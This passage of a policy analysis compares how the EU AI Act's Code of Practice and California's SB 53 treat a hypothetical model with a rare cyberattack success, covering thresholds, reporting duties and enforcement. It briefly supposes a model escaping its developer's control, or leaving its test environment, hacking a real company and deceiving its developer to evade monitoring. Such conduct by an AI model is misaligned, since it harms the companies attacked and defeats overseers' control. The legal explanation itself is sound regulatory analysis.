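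The company also has to reassess the model if something materially undermines its case for release, such as a serious incident, new tools, more computing per task or better test methods. A new harness like those that greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 could require a reassessment. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

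The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's information is insufficient or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It could therefore run the simulated attack another 200 times. If an evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could request further safeguards. It could also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.

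### What California leaves to the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The invented company is one of them. A smaller company with the same model would have to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but would not have to publish a risk assessment.

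California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for them, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify a threshold, a safety margin, a standard for elicitation or a number of test runs. It is also unclear whether the law requires outside testing, or whether a developer's framework could simply say that it uses none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not.

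The developer must comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the invented company's framework requires stronger safeguards at a measured success rate of 10%, the company doesn't have to add any at a measured rate of 5%. But if the framework also promises a margin for uncertainty, the attorney general could ask why the company ignored an interval that reaches 25%.

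A company that promises less therefore has less to violate. It can also weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The main pressure to promise more is publicity, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' frameworks.

Before or at release, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It is unclear whether the summary must include the one success in 20. The company could probably report that the model stayed below its threshold. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It would be risky to announce that the model "cannot" carry out such an attack when the company has a record of it doing so.

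The legal definition of catastrophic risk affects what the company has to assess. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
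- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

An attack on an electricity company could meet California's definition, because a long blackout can kill people. The same attack might not count if a skilled criminal guided the model throughout, because the definition's second category requires a lack of meaningful human oversight. A thousand separate attacks that each cost a small firm $2 million might not count either, although together they would do $2 billion of damage. The Code has neither restriction, and its definition of cyber risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers.

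The Code and the California law also differ on which incidents developers must report and how quickly. A successful attack inside a secure simulation is probably not reportable under either. A model might instead leave its test environment and break into a real company, causing moderate damage but no injuries. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. In California, developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". This break-in would probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

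### The result under each regime

This is what each regime requires of the invented company:

| Duty | EU, if the company has signed the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Look for rare successes | Yes, through rigorous tests and realistic elicitation. Unclear: how many runs, and which attacker to match | Only as far as its own framework requires |
| Record the result | Yes, and keep it for at least ten years after release | No explicit duty to record single test results. Unclear: how detailed its records must be |
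| Disclose the result | To the AI Office. The public may see only a summary | In a public summary. Unclear: whether it must mention the one success |
| Act on the result | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable after a safety margin, or soon will be. Unclear: how large the margin must be | Only as far as its own framework requires |

The Code is stricter than SB 53 for a borderline model. A company in California could meet the Code's standard voluntarily, and may find it easier to use one policy everywhere. METR (2025) wrote an example framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53.

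Other states have followed California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 among state measures that reflect an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike SB 53, includes a duty to register. For a borderline model, the Illinois measure mainly extends the same approach to another state. Even with published frameworks, much would still depend on the threshold each company chooses.

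### Smaller models with one dangerous ability

Critics can object that computing power and revenue are poor guides to danger. A small company could use 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both computing thresholds, to train a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at attacking industrial control systems. If that model succeeded in ten of 20 runs, it would be much more worrying than the invented model, but California's law would not apply to its developer.

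California's legislators knew about this gap. The law states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. Late amendments nevertheless excluded models below the computing threshold, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

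These criteria are best defended as a way to select which companies to examine. They don't imply that other companies' models are safe. A company can estimate its computing use before training begins, whereas a rule based on dangerous capabilities would require someone to test every model first to find out which ones it covers. The criteria also spare small companies the cost of assessments that would usually find nothing.

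This reply works only if the authorities can also examine models that the criteria miss. The Commission can do this by designating a model below the computing threshold. But the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and exceptional ability in one dangerous area may not be enough. A model that could only attack control systems might not count as general-purpose. The reply is much weaker in California, which has no power of designation.

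The capability level required by the EU's definition also rises as the best models improve. If the best models of 2028 are far ahead of today's, a small model that matches today's best would no longer have "high impact capabilities" under the Act, even if it could still do just as much damage. California's fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

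The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations can also include too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission consider criteria based on capabilities. Such criteria would help with both problems if regulators used a quick, inexpensive test of a few dangerous skills to decide which models to examine closely. The test would still miss some rare successes, but it would track dangerous capabilities more closely than a count of operations does.

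### How the rules work in practice

Both regimes depend on someone checking what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to do this and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who assess these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. A tester at the invented company who thought that managers had made only 20 runs to avoid a clearer answer would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or created such a danger.

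*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more favourable. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an open question, and that detail would largely determine what happened to the invented model. The contributors know the subject well, but some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, which readers may want to take into account.

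More outside testing will not help much if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one of the 40 led to binding action.

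These figures measure public responses, so they probably understate how often companies act. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, or without saying who found it. Nearly all the reports also date from before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. Still, the public gets little reassurance from a fix that nobody outside the company can verify.

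The Code should improve on this because signatories must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release a model. SB 53 requires companies to publish only the extent of the evaluators' involvement, so a company could report that outsiders tested its model without explaining what it did about their findings.

It is too early to judge enforcement. By late November 2026, the Commission had had its enforcement powers for less than four months. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. That summary will be anonymised, so it may give the number of incidents companies reported but not identify the models or developers.
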